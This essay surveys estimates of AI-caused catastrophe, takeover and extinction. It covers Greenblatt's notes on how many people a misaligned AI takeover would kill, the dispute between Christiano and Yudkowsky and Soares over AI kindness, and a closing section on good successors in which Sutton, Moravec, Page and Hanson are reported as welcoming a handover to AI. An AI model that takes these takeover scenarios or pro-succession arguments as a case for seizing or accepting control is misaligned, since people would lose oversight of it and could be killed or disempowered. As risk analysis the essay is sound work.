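The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject in May and June 2026 with *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which again defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 there will be a much smaller event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If progress is rapid, they saw roughly a 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040. That forecast concerns who holds power, but the rulers would be human and their rule need not be permanent. The results include no figure for AI takeover.

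### Widening the list of bad outcomes

The institute had come closer to separating the outcomes in the spring of 2023, when it had 11 people worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for eight weeks. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This is far narrower than Bostrom's use of the term, because it leaves out a future in which humans prosper under permanent AI rule. By the end, the median worried participant gave AI a 20% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12%.

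The organisers then extended the deadline to a thousand years and added outcomes in which misaligned AI halves the population or AI drives human well-being below 4 out of 10. The medians were now 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* presents this as evidence that the groups agree more over longer periods and about a broader set of harms. The groups do agree more when both changes are made, but the medians don't show which change narrowed the gap more. The sceptics' dates suggest that the longer deadline mattered a lot. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

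The question about displacement comes closest in these studies to covering who governs the long-term future, but it leaves out whose values would govern. AIs that faithfully carried out human wishes could also be the main force in the world, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that some participants would not see displacement as bad.

Rob Bensinger, who later helped write *The Problem*, asked directly about loss of value in a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four people replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The median was 30% when he asked about the same loss happening because AIs did not do what the people deploying them intended.

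Bensinger's questions do not mention human survival. A respondent who expected AIs to kill everyone and then fill the galaxies with happy minds could reasonably answer close to zero, while one who expected humans to live on comfortably as AIs wasted everything else should answer close to 100%. In the Persuasion Tournament, which asked about extinction, the first respondent would have answered close to 100% and the second close to zero.

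### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, three philosophers estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by listing four things that might save it. The technology might stall, humanity might ban it, the AIs' goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is

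0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

A 10% chance of success at each of the four stages gives a risk of about 66%, while a 90% chance at each gives a risk of 0.01%. The philosophers consider the most optimistic numbers unreasonable and estimate the risk at 5% or more.

The paper defines "destroyed" as extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. This excludes cases in which AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The time frame is a few thousand years. According to the paper, readers can substitute another definition without substantively affecting its arguments, although a stricter notion of doom will have a lower probability.

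The choice of outcome affects the probabilities that are multiplied together. An AI that rules the world but leaves people free in private has taken over, even though its goals save humanity in the philosophers' sense. Someone estimating the probability of takeover therefore has to give the third safeguard a lower chance of success. If that chance falls from 50% to an illustrative 30%, the overall probability rises from 6.25% to 8.75%.

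The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar method in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that no near miss leads people to shut it down, and 80% that it can then kill or disempower everyone. The product is about 2.6%. He separately gave about an 8% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. He also thinks that most of the value at stake will be lost in futures that are merely much worse than they could have been, but he did not quantify that loss.

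His review also shows how easily these outcomes are confused. In one place he describes the 2.6% as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and in another as the probability he gives to extinction from misalignment. Only the first description, which is broader, fits the last step of his calculation.

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research estimated about a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction.

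### Which numbers can be compared

| Source | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's survey | 2021 | Future worth drastically less because AIs don't do what their deployers intended | 30% (median) |
| Hadshar | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Hadshar | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humans within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
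| Christiano | 2023 | Takeover kills most humans within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI, with or without takeover | 20% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover, whether or not humans survive | 22% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023 | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse, by 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, worried group 20% |
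| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 2025 | AI causes extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy within a few thousand years | At least 5% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2025 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% (median) |
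| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of humans within five years, by 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | About 35% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Above 10% |

The most reliable comparisons are between groups that answered the same question, such as the superforecasters and AI experts of 2022. The 2026 panel used the same death toll and deadline as the 2022 tournament, so their figures are also fairly comparable. The 2026 experts gave at most 10% even assuming rapid progress, while the 2022 AI experts gave 12% without that assumption. This doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried, because the panels consisted of different people. Christiano's 22% and Shlegeris's 35% both refer to takeover whether or not anyone dies, but they were made three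 years apart and have different deadlines.

Estimates for different outcomes still conflict if the narrower outcome is given the higher probability. Hubinger put the chance that every human dies within ten years at more than 10%. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% to a slightly broader outcome with a deadline more than seventy years away, so the difference in definitions cannot explain the gap.

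People who give different estimates may not disagree if the higher estimate is for the broader outcome. The AI authors' 5% for extinction or disempowerment and the tournament experts' 3% for extinction could come from people with identical views, as could Shlegeris's 35% for takeover and a figure of 9% for extinction.

Hardly any of these estimates cover partial loss of value. Of those in the table, only Christiano's 46% is clearly broad enough to include a mistake like the charter that leaves most galaxies idle. Such a mistake would fall within the 15 percentage points he gives to dystopias, unwise commitments and similar outcomes. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who estimates survival and flourishing separately, is one of the few people to have quantified how much value humanity might still lose if it survives.

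## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

The guess that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction comes from Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who explained his reasoning in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He also guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of the people alive at the time, averaged over possible takeovers that range from killing almost nobody to killing everyone. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and doubts that moderate disagreements about the numbers should change what anyone does. But he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

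### What Greenblatt counts

Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. These AIs act egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans controls them. He excludes cases in which AIs buy their power from people and mostly keep their side of the deals. His percentages therefore don't cover a slow handover through honest bargains, even though that could also leave AIs in charge forever.

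His definition of death is broader than usual. It includes changing people without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as dying or if it makes them extremely different people. For example, everyone would count as dead if an AI rewired all human brains to approve of it. Uploading someone also counts as death unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead in this sense within 300 years. People knowingly choosing to turn themselves into something very inhuman doesn't count as extinction.

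### Deaths from the takeover itself

AIs might kill many people to make a takeover more likely to succeed or to make power easier to keep. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are relatively weak, since humans could still threaten them. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. On the other hand, an AI might need human allies for a while. Greenblatt guesses that, if nothing else causes extinction first, the takeover itself would kill 25% of people in expectation and have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

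Several readers thought this estimate was too low. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt said he had based it partly on human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of a country's people. One reader objected that coup leaders hold back because they want a population to rule, and AIs wouldn't need one. Greenblatt answered that mass killing early on would provoke a stronger response, while the AI could instead build up power gradually. He added that once the AI had no response to fear, killing people would hardly improve its chances.

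This is a good answer if the AI is patient and has no rivals. Another reader pointed out that if several misaligned AIs exist, each has a reason to act before the others do, which makes riskier plans more attractive.

### Why sparing people might be cheap

Once AIs had all the power, they would probably build on an enormous scale. That could kill humans as a by-product, for instance if waste heat boiled the oceans or machines took the planet apart for material. Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that everyone would die if the AIs had no motive to prevent it, but he thinks a very slight motive could be enough.

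Sparing people would set the AIs back mainly by delaying them, since more galaxies become unreachable the longer they wait. Greenblatt expects that keeping humans physically alive would delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They could keep expanding their industry until they were able to build shelters, move everyone inside, and only then do whatever ruins the planet. He estimates that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. Leaving the Earth in good condition would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

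If about four billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of them is four. Whether an AI would give up four galaxies to let humans live depends on how it cares about humans. One reader compared its choice to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer that humans live and still always choose the extra galaxies.

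Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a small share of what it has, however much that is. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He granted that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged wouldn't make an exception for humans. The reader still thought that people are more likely than AIs to give up a share in this way, and nobody in the exchange had evidence to settle the disagreement.

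### Where a motive could come from

An AI might care slightly about humans because of preferences it picked up in training. It might also keep humans alive as part of a trade with another civilisation that cared about them and offered something in return. The AI could meet such a civilisation in space, or bargain with one it never meets, which philosophers call acausal trade. In this kind of trade, each side works out what the other would want and does its part, expecting the other to reason in the same way. The other side could be aliens, or humans in another branch of a quantum multiverse who kept control of their AIs.

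Greenblatt originally gave an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive from some source. In the later discussion he put a 35% chance on AIs caring enough in themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. He gave 75% to trade providing such a motive, if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If care and trade are independent, the chance of at least one is

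1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84,

which is close to his 85%. But the 75% has two conditions attached. Suppose they hold only half the time. The chance that trade helps is then 37.5%, and the chance of a motive from either source drops to 59%. Greenblatt also accepts that the two sources are correlated, because a world in which caring about weaker beings is rare has fewer AIs that care and fewer civilisations willing to pay.

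### How a slight motive could fail

An AI with a slight wish to keep humans alive might still let them die if it was impatient. It would not accept a month's delay to save them if that meant losing much more than a millionth of everything it wanted. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely, because impatient AIs gain less from distant rewards and are more willing to make deals with humans.

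Competition could have the same effect. If several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't coordinate, one that slowed down for the sake of humans might lose a substantial share to the others. An AI could also never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these take very little effort. AIs might be better at this, but Greenblatt considers neglect plausible, if unlikely.

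He first gave a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. He then cut this to 15%, because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, worth over a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which would probably overcome most of these obstacles. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

The possibility that AIs don't want to expand quickly adds a little to this. He estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

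Without trade, the only motive is the AI's own care, at 35%. The product is then about 0.30, and expansion would kill most people about 70% of the time. So Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on bargains with civilisations that nobody has ever observed. When a reader asked how much of his optimism came from trade, he guessed 60%, with the other 40% coming from AIs being slightly nice in themselves.

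### AIs that want to harm people

Greenblatt gives an 8% chance that many people die because AIs actively want to kill them or do something equivalent, including a 4% chance of extinction. AIs might form strong preferences about humans because humans are prominent in their training. But he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. Someone else might also pay an AI to carry out a threat against humans, though it is unclear why anyone would target such a powerless group.

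A reader raised another objection, that an AI acting on a slight concern for humans might also act on a slight desire to make the Earth beautiful or fill it with other intelligent life, which could kill everyone. Greenblatt replied that an AI could remake the Earth and still keep humans alive using few resources.

### The sum

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die, including the extinction cases |
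| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die in expectation, including the extinction cases |
| A wish to harm people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the extinction cases |

The 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which expansion hasn't already caused extinction, so the total chance of extinction is about

15% + 0.85 × 5% + 4% ≈ 23%,

which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that around 35% of people die. Expected deaths are then

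0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

or roughly half of everyone alive.

He doesn't break down the 35%, but his other numbers roughly reproduce it. They imply that, if there is no extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and a wish to harm people perhaps 3%. The total is about 36% after allowing for overlap between these causes.

Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and of the chance that it effectively causes extinction from 15% to about 25%. He warned that much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. With the new 25% estimate, the chance of extinction from all causes, given a takeover, is about 33%. A takeover risk of 35% would then imply almost a 12% chance of extinction by takeover, up from 9%.

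### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would leave no survivors. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they reject most hopes that some people would survive, mainly because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

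Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that AIs would not leave Earth its sunlight just because they would lose little energy by doing so. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's usual sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he would not give even though he would hardly notice the loss.

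Yudkowsky also does not expect humans to be able to trade for the sunlight. The economic result that two countries can both gain from trade, even if one is better at producing everything, assumes that both continue to exist. When cars arrived, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay, and horses were sent to the glue factory. An AI could likewise get more out of the sunlight than humans could offer in return. This is a strong objection to the idea that humans could secure the sunlight through trade, but it doesn't affect Greenblatt's argument, in which someone else compensates the AI.

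Yudkowsky's Arnault comparison is also aimed only at the claim that AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and he calculates that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight reaching the Earth, would be enough to run every human body. Yudkowsky and Greenblatt agree that AIs would have enough resources to keep humans alive and that completely indifferent AIs wouldn't do it. They disagree about how likely complete indifference is.

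In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will acquire such a preference. They argue that even if AIs did, it probably wouldn't save anyone, because their other preferences would distort it. For example, people who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony if they could, and an AI fond of humans might similarly want to change humans.

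"Free people getting what they want" could also be interpreted in many ways. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples to illustrate how narrow the target is, not as predictions.

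A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave another reason for pessimism, arguing that any AIs that take over will be ones whose training went badly wrong. Getting an AI to care about people in a way that still works when it is superintelligent would require most of alignment to go right, and then there would probably be no takeover. This reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little, including because of trade, at 10–15% at most, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. Greenblatt replied to a similar objection that humans give some weight to what other creatures want, even though that is also a narrow target.

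### Is a little kindness rare?

Christiano had already argued with Soares about this in 2023. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that Soares and Yudkowsky were far too confident in arguing that AIs would use humans for their atoms. He defined kindness as a willingness to spend some resources on helping weak creatures get what they want, and believed humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources this way. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% sure that AIs would spend less than a trillionth.

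Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and they have some kindness. Christiano argued that it would be surprising if AIs had a million times less. Human kindness evolved without anyone designing it, so kindness doesn't seem to require deliberate effort. Training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose such a tiny amount of it. AIs also learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind.

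Soares replied that even humans aren't kind in the relevant sense. He suspected that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. He also argued that an AI might grant people's wishes in a way that only the most careful people would survive. Christiano answered that ordinary people who find that someone hates their help will try to help in some other way. He argued that an AI could notice that people don't want to be killed without solving moral philosophy.

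Soares was partly persuaded, and came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He conceded that it might be misleading to tell people they would die without mentioning that an AI might store their minds and run them later. But when Greenblatt's notes came out in 2025, Soares still expected that any weak preference an AI had about humans would become distorted. He added that most ways of selling copies of people to aliens would involve something most people would call death.

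The concession affects Greenblatt's figures less than ordinary extinction estimates, which count only deaths. Greenblatt would also count it as extinction if an AI kept all eight billion people alive but altered them beyond recognition.

Christiano is probably right that near-certainty about AI indifference is hard to justify when the only known example is evidence against it, though a single example is also weak evidence for optimism. He didn't think human survival depended only on whether AIs were kind. His 50% estimate included cases where AIs care a bit but fail to coordinate, where people die in the fighting, and where AIs have preferences that conflict with human survival. He also thought bargaining with other civilisations mattered more than kindness.

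### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In 2026, John Clark Levin responded to Greenblatt with a higher estimate, that an AI takeover would kill around 89% of people in expectation. He thinks AIs would probably kill either very few people or nearly everybody, so he is most skeptical of the half of Greenblatt's expected deaths that come from takeovers without extinction.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back. In Greenblatt's scenario, AIs might let billions die as a side effect of construction but care just enough to preserve the rest. Levin replies that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, so the AIs would either lose or have to exterminate them. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they collapse. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but if the army is defeated, a massacre can soon follow.

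Levin compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only half of the passengers. The comparison is less convincing for AIs that want to spare people, since they could adjust their actions to limit deaths. Levin doubts that AIs will be so calculating. When present-day AIs defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into something like psychosis or a malicious persona, and such an AI might destroy humanity even if doing so caused it great harm.

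He gives the following chances for superintelligence in general, whether or not it takes over:

- 29% that it causes extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of humans, in zoo-like conditions;
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99% of people;
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%.

Levin doesn't show how he gets from these chances to 89%. The figure fits if every takeover falls into the first two groups and the second group averages 50% deaths:

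(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89.

If that is the calculation, it assumes that takeovers never leave almost everyone alive. Suppose 10 of the 63 points represent takeovers in which AIs keep humans safe. Expected deaths given a takeover then fall to about 70%. Levin's argument that intermediate death tolls are unlikely doesn't rule out such cases, because their death tolls would be near zero.

On the same reading, 29 of the 37 percentage points assigned to takeover, or 78%, are for outcomes in which humanity goes extinct or only a few people survive in a zoo. For someone who puts the chance of takeover at 35%, as Shlegeris does, the chance of one of those outcomes is 27%. The same person's chance of extinction alone would be 9% using Greenblatt's original figure, and close to 35% if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

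## Cosmopolitan arguments about minds with foreign values

AIs that took over would decide what happens to every galaxy within reach, as well as whether humans survive. Cosmopolitans hold that minds utterly unlike ours can matter, along with whatever they love and build, so they also ask whether what the AIs do with those galaxies could be valuable. But this view does not imply that whatever minds people happen to build will make something good of the universe, and many cosmopolitans expect the ones now being built to waste everything.

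In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "We do!" They care about minds that run on transistors and share no human desires. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday and that freezing 21st-century values forever would be dystopian. But they expect a rushed superintelligence to produce a future that would horrify cosmopolitans as much as it would horrify people with a particular attachment to humans.

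### Why strange minds might make a worthless future

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* concludes that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals come, reliably and in detail, from human morals. He says that the conclusion rests on about three quarters of everything he had blogged by then, so the steps need some reconstruction:

1. Worthwhile things exist because something that values them works to bring them about.
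2. The qualities that would make an alien civilisation admirable, such as consciousness, enjoyment, variety and concern for others, matter to people because of particular values that human evolution happened to produce. A mind can be very intelligent without those values.
3. A mind that lacks one of them won't put itself right, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
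4. Losing just one can ruin the future, even if the mind keeps all the others.
5. A superintelligence in control of everything would push its own goals as far as they go.

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It would find the best possible experience and replay it forever. An efficient agent tries new things only while it expects to find something better, and then sticks with the best it has found. People want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a quirk of evolution that most possible minds would lack. He also imagines a mind that cares about the feeling of discovery but not about discovering anything, and one that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure the second is possible.

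Soares and Bensinger argue in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022) that cosmopolitanism is a specific value found in humans, and that it doesn't mean averaging the wishes of all possible minds. They imagine humans meeting a species of ant-people who would gladly kill them and lay eggs in the corpses, and who hold back only because humans are well armed. Humans might grow fond of the ants anyway, but the ants would not return the feeling, and would wipe out humanity if they had all the power. If the ants were about to wipe out a weaker species, a good cosmopolitan would protect the victims rather than look for a compromise between compassion and the lack of it.

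A person who wants a universe full of different minds can't give absolute power to a mind that doesn't want such a universe. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance. An AI could also have complicated goals and still not create such a universe. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns humans and young alien civilisations for fuel, then fills galaxies with puppet shows that have no audience, though no two puppets ever make the same speech.

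### From "not guaranteed" to "unlikely"

These steps give good reason to think that nothing guarantees a worthwhile future. Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion, partly because he thinks the vast majority of possible goal-maximisers would settle into repetition. But counting possible minds can't establish how likely that outcome is, because developers don't draw a mind at random from all the possible ones. Most books make sense even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. The probability depends on which goals training tends to produce.

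Soares also argues that evolution selected creatures for leaving descendants over many generations, often in societies where they had to get along, whereas AI developers select for whatever makes a system capable as soon as possible. He therefore expects even a random alien species to share more with humans than a misaligned AI would, and to do better things with the galaxies. He is especially pessimistic about consciousness. If people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, he would give about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them were conscious. He offers this estimate off the cuff, and it rests on a partial theory of consciousness that the essay only hints at, so it is hard for others to check.

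John David Pressman, a writer who also trains AI agents, argued the other side in 2025. He thinks the range of minds looks much narrower in practice than in theory, because networks trained in different ways, on different kinds of data, learn similar internal representations of the world. He also thinks working agents will need something like boredom. Language models easily get stuck repeating a word, since each repetition makes the next more likely. A useful agent therefore needs a way to break out of loops and, over longer periods, a drive to explore when it stops learning.

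Pressman concedes that an AI could understand the world much as people do and still aim to make paperclips. He also accepts that some kinds of machine boredom would have no value. His evidence weakens the claim that AI minds will be wholly alien, but it doesn't show that any of their goals will be good.

The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is also open to doubt. Suppose an AI wants many things, including that conscious beings flourish. If it gives each goal some share of the galaxies, even a small share could hold more flourishing than the Earth ever has. If it instead puts all matter to whichever use scores highest, it may leave nothing for flourishing. The claim that one missing value ruins everything assumes the second kind of AI. Some AIs may be like that, but to conclude that there would be "almost nothing of worth", Yudkowsky needs to show that nearly all of them would be, and he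 hasn't.

### Good successors

Christiano wrote an essay in 2018 about when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. A good successor is an AI that people could reasonably hand the universe to. More exactly, he would rather put it in control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth

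0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

so a good successor has to achieve at least 90% of what an aligned AI would.

Giving extinction a value of zero is an assumption. As one reader pointed out, other intelligent life might arise in the region of space that an AI from Earth would otherwise fill. In that case, a worthless AI that kept expanding would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everybody.

Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building them. He thought that further reflection could lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%. The figure covers the rest of the universe and leaves out what happens to people on Earth.

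Christiano also distinguished whether an AI is conscious from whether it wants things that would be good if they happened, which sympathetic people tend to confuse. People shouldn't mistreat a conscious AI, but it could still have terrible goals, and its goals matter most for the long-run future. He feared that people who argued for the welfare of AIs would become happy with whatever the AIs chose to do, especially once companies could build AIs designed to win sympathy.

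Optimists often picture AIs as humanity's children, spreading across space and making their own odd kind of art. Christiano thought comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread across space instead, maximising some strange equivalent of profit. He thought this might be valuable in itself, but that it certainly wasn't obvious. Matthew Barnett quotes Christiano's argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) but is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs, partly on utilitarian grounds.

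*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)*, a 2023 commentary written by a human with help from GPT-4, finds faults in both of the essay's comparisons. Unlike AIs, children share a biology and much experience with their parents. AIs might have feelings, which corporations don't, and corporations operate under laws that a state enforces. The legal difference makes the PepsiCo example more worrying, since nobody could regulate an AI that had already taken over.

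### The golden rule and the simulated civilisation

Christiano nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He begins with the golden rule. People help strangers who can never repay them, partly because they would want help if their positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. If alignment is very hard, humanity's relationship to an unaligned AI may resemble its relationship to an alien species, except that humans have all the power because they got here first. A good cosmic citizen might hand over control rather than take a large risk of extinction. Christiano would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity. Real AIs don't, so he invented one that nearly does:

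1. Run a simulation of the Earth, restarting as needed, until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. Stop when that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours.
3. Show its members the real world and give them control of it.

If every civilisation handed its world to people it had simulated, each would lose its own world but receive another's, which seems better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit this by accepting another world while keeping their own. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first, and handing over only to those who would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated and tested themselves. If one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes ten times the resources.

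A civilisation facing this choice also has a selfish reason to join in. It can't be sure that it lives in the real world, and if it is the one in the simulation, it gets out by being generous.

Christiano called the plan hideously intractable and completely insane. A reader doubted that anyone could predict what a simulated species would do with power, and thought this might be about as hard as alignment. The 2023 commentary adds that the simulated people might suffer terribly, and that the plan relies heavily on the word "nice" without clearly defining it. These objections don't refute the narrower point that anyone who would accept the swap has agreed that at least one unaligned AI would be a good successor. Christiano suspects that if there is one, there are many more, and that where the boundary lies could be the most useful question in moral philosophy.

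Soares would probably not accept the swap. Christiano has a weak intuition that moral value doesn't depend on fine details of a civilisation's history, such as whether its planets were 10% smaller. Soares guesses that a random alien species in control of this part of the universe would produce orders of magnitude less value than humans would, even humans who never built superintelligence. A species from a simulated Earth should be closer to us than a random alien, but on his view it could still fall far short of 90%. They disagree about how much two evolved, civilisation-building species would have in common, and humans are the only known example.

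Some readers objected that a successor can't be both good and unaligned. They argued that if people would be glad to hand the universe to an AI, they must expect its values to be close to their own, so it is aligned in the sense that matters. Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges, while an AI that ignores its operator and happens to want good things is not.

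The objectors are right that people can only judge a successor by values they hold themselves. But people with an aligned AI can go on thinking about what they want and change their minds, which they cannot do once they have handed over to a successor. For that reason, Christiano would choose an aligned AI even over an unaligned one that was probably good, and he treats the good successor as a plan B.

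### People who welcome AI successors

Others would hand over control to machines without any test. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, expected intelligent machines to make their own way in the universe "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought competition would push both human and machine minds towards whatever form works best, so humanlike minds would not last long whichever side won.

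Yudkowsky and Soares quote remarks in which Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, asked his audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone. He then asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form", and called it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last forever. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton described AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", which people should embrace with courage and pride.

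Sutton also has political and moral reasons. He told a conference in 2025 that both AI and human flourishing come from decentralised cooperation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He opposes central control based on fear. At the University of Toronto, he argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports.

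His case for inevitability has four parts: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will end up with the most power. Even if all four are true, the result could still be dreadful, just as the death of the Sun is inevitable but people don't embrace it. The point about slavery is serious, but it concerns how to treat conscious AIs, not whether their goals are good. Yudkowsky and Soares share the concern and would avoid the problem by not building such minds until people understand them much better.

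Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly wanted many kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win, and called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting. But "best" here can only mean best at winning, and an automated version of a company like PepsiCo might be excellent at that.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values will keep changing even if nobody builds AI, and that people from 1500 would find much of modern life offensive. He asks why artificial descendants should have to keep our values if it is acceptable for biological descendants to have values that seem strange to us. He adds that AIs would grow out of human culture and take part in the human economy, so they would inherit a good deal from us. Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future.

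Yudkowsky would answer that moral change can be an improvement only by some standard, and that the standard is in human brains. People who gave up old customs still cared about happiness and love, and mostly found better ways to pursue them, whereas a paperclip maximiser doesn't pursue them at all. This argument is convincing for a paperclip maximiser, but less so for the kind of AI Hanson expects, which has learned from human culture and kept half of what people care about.

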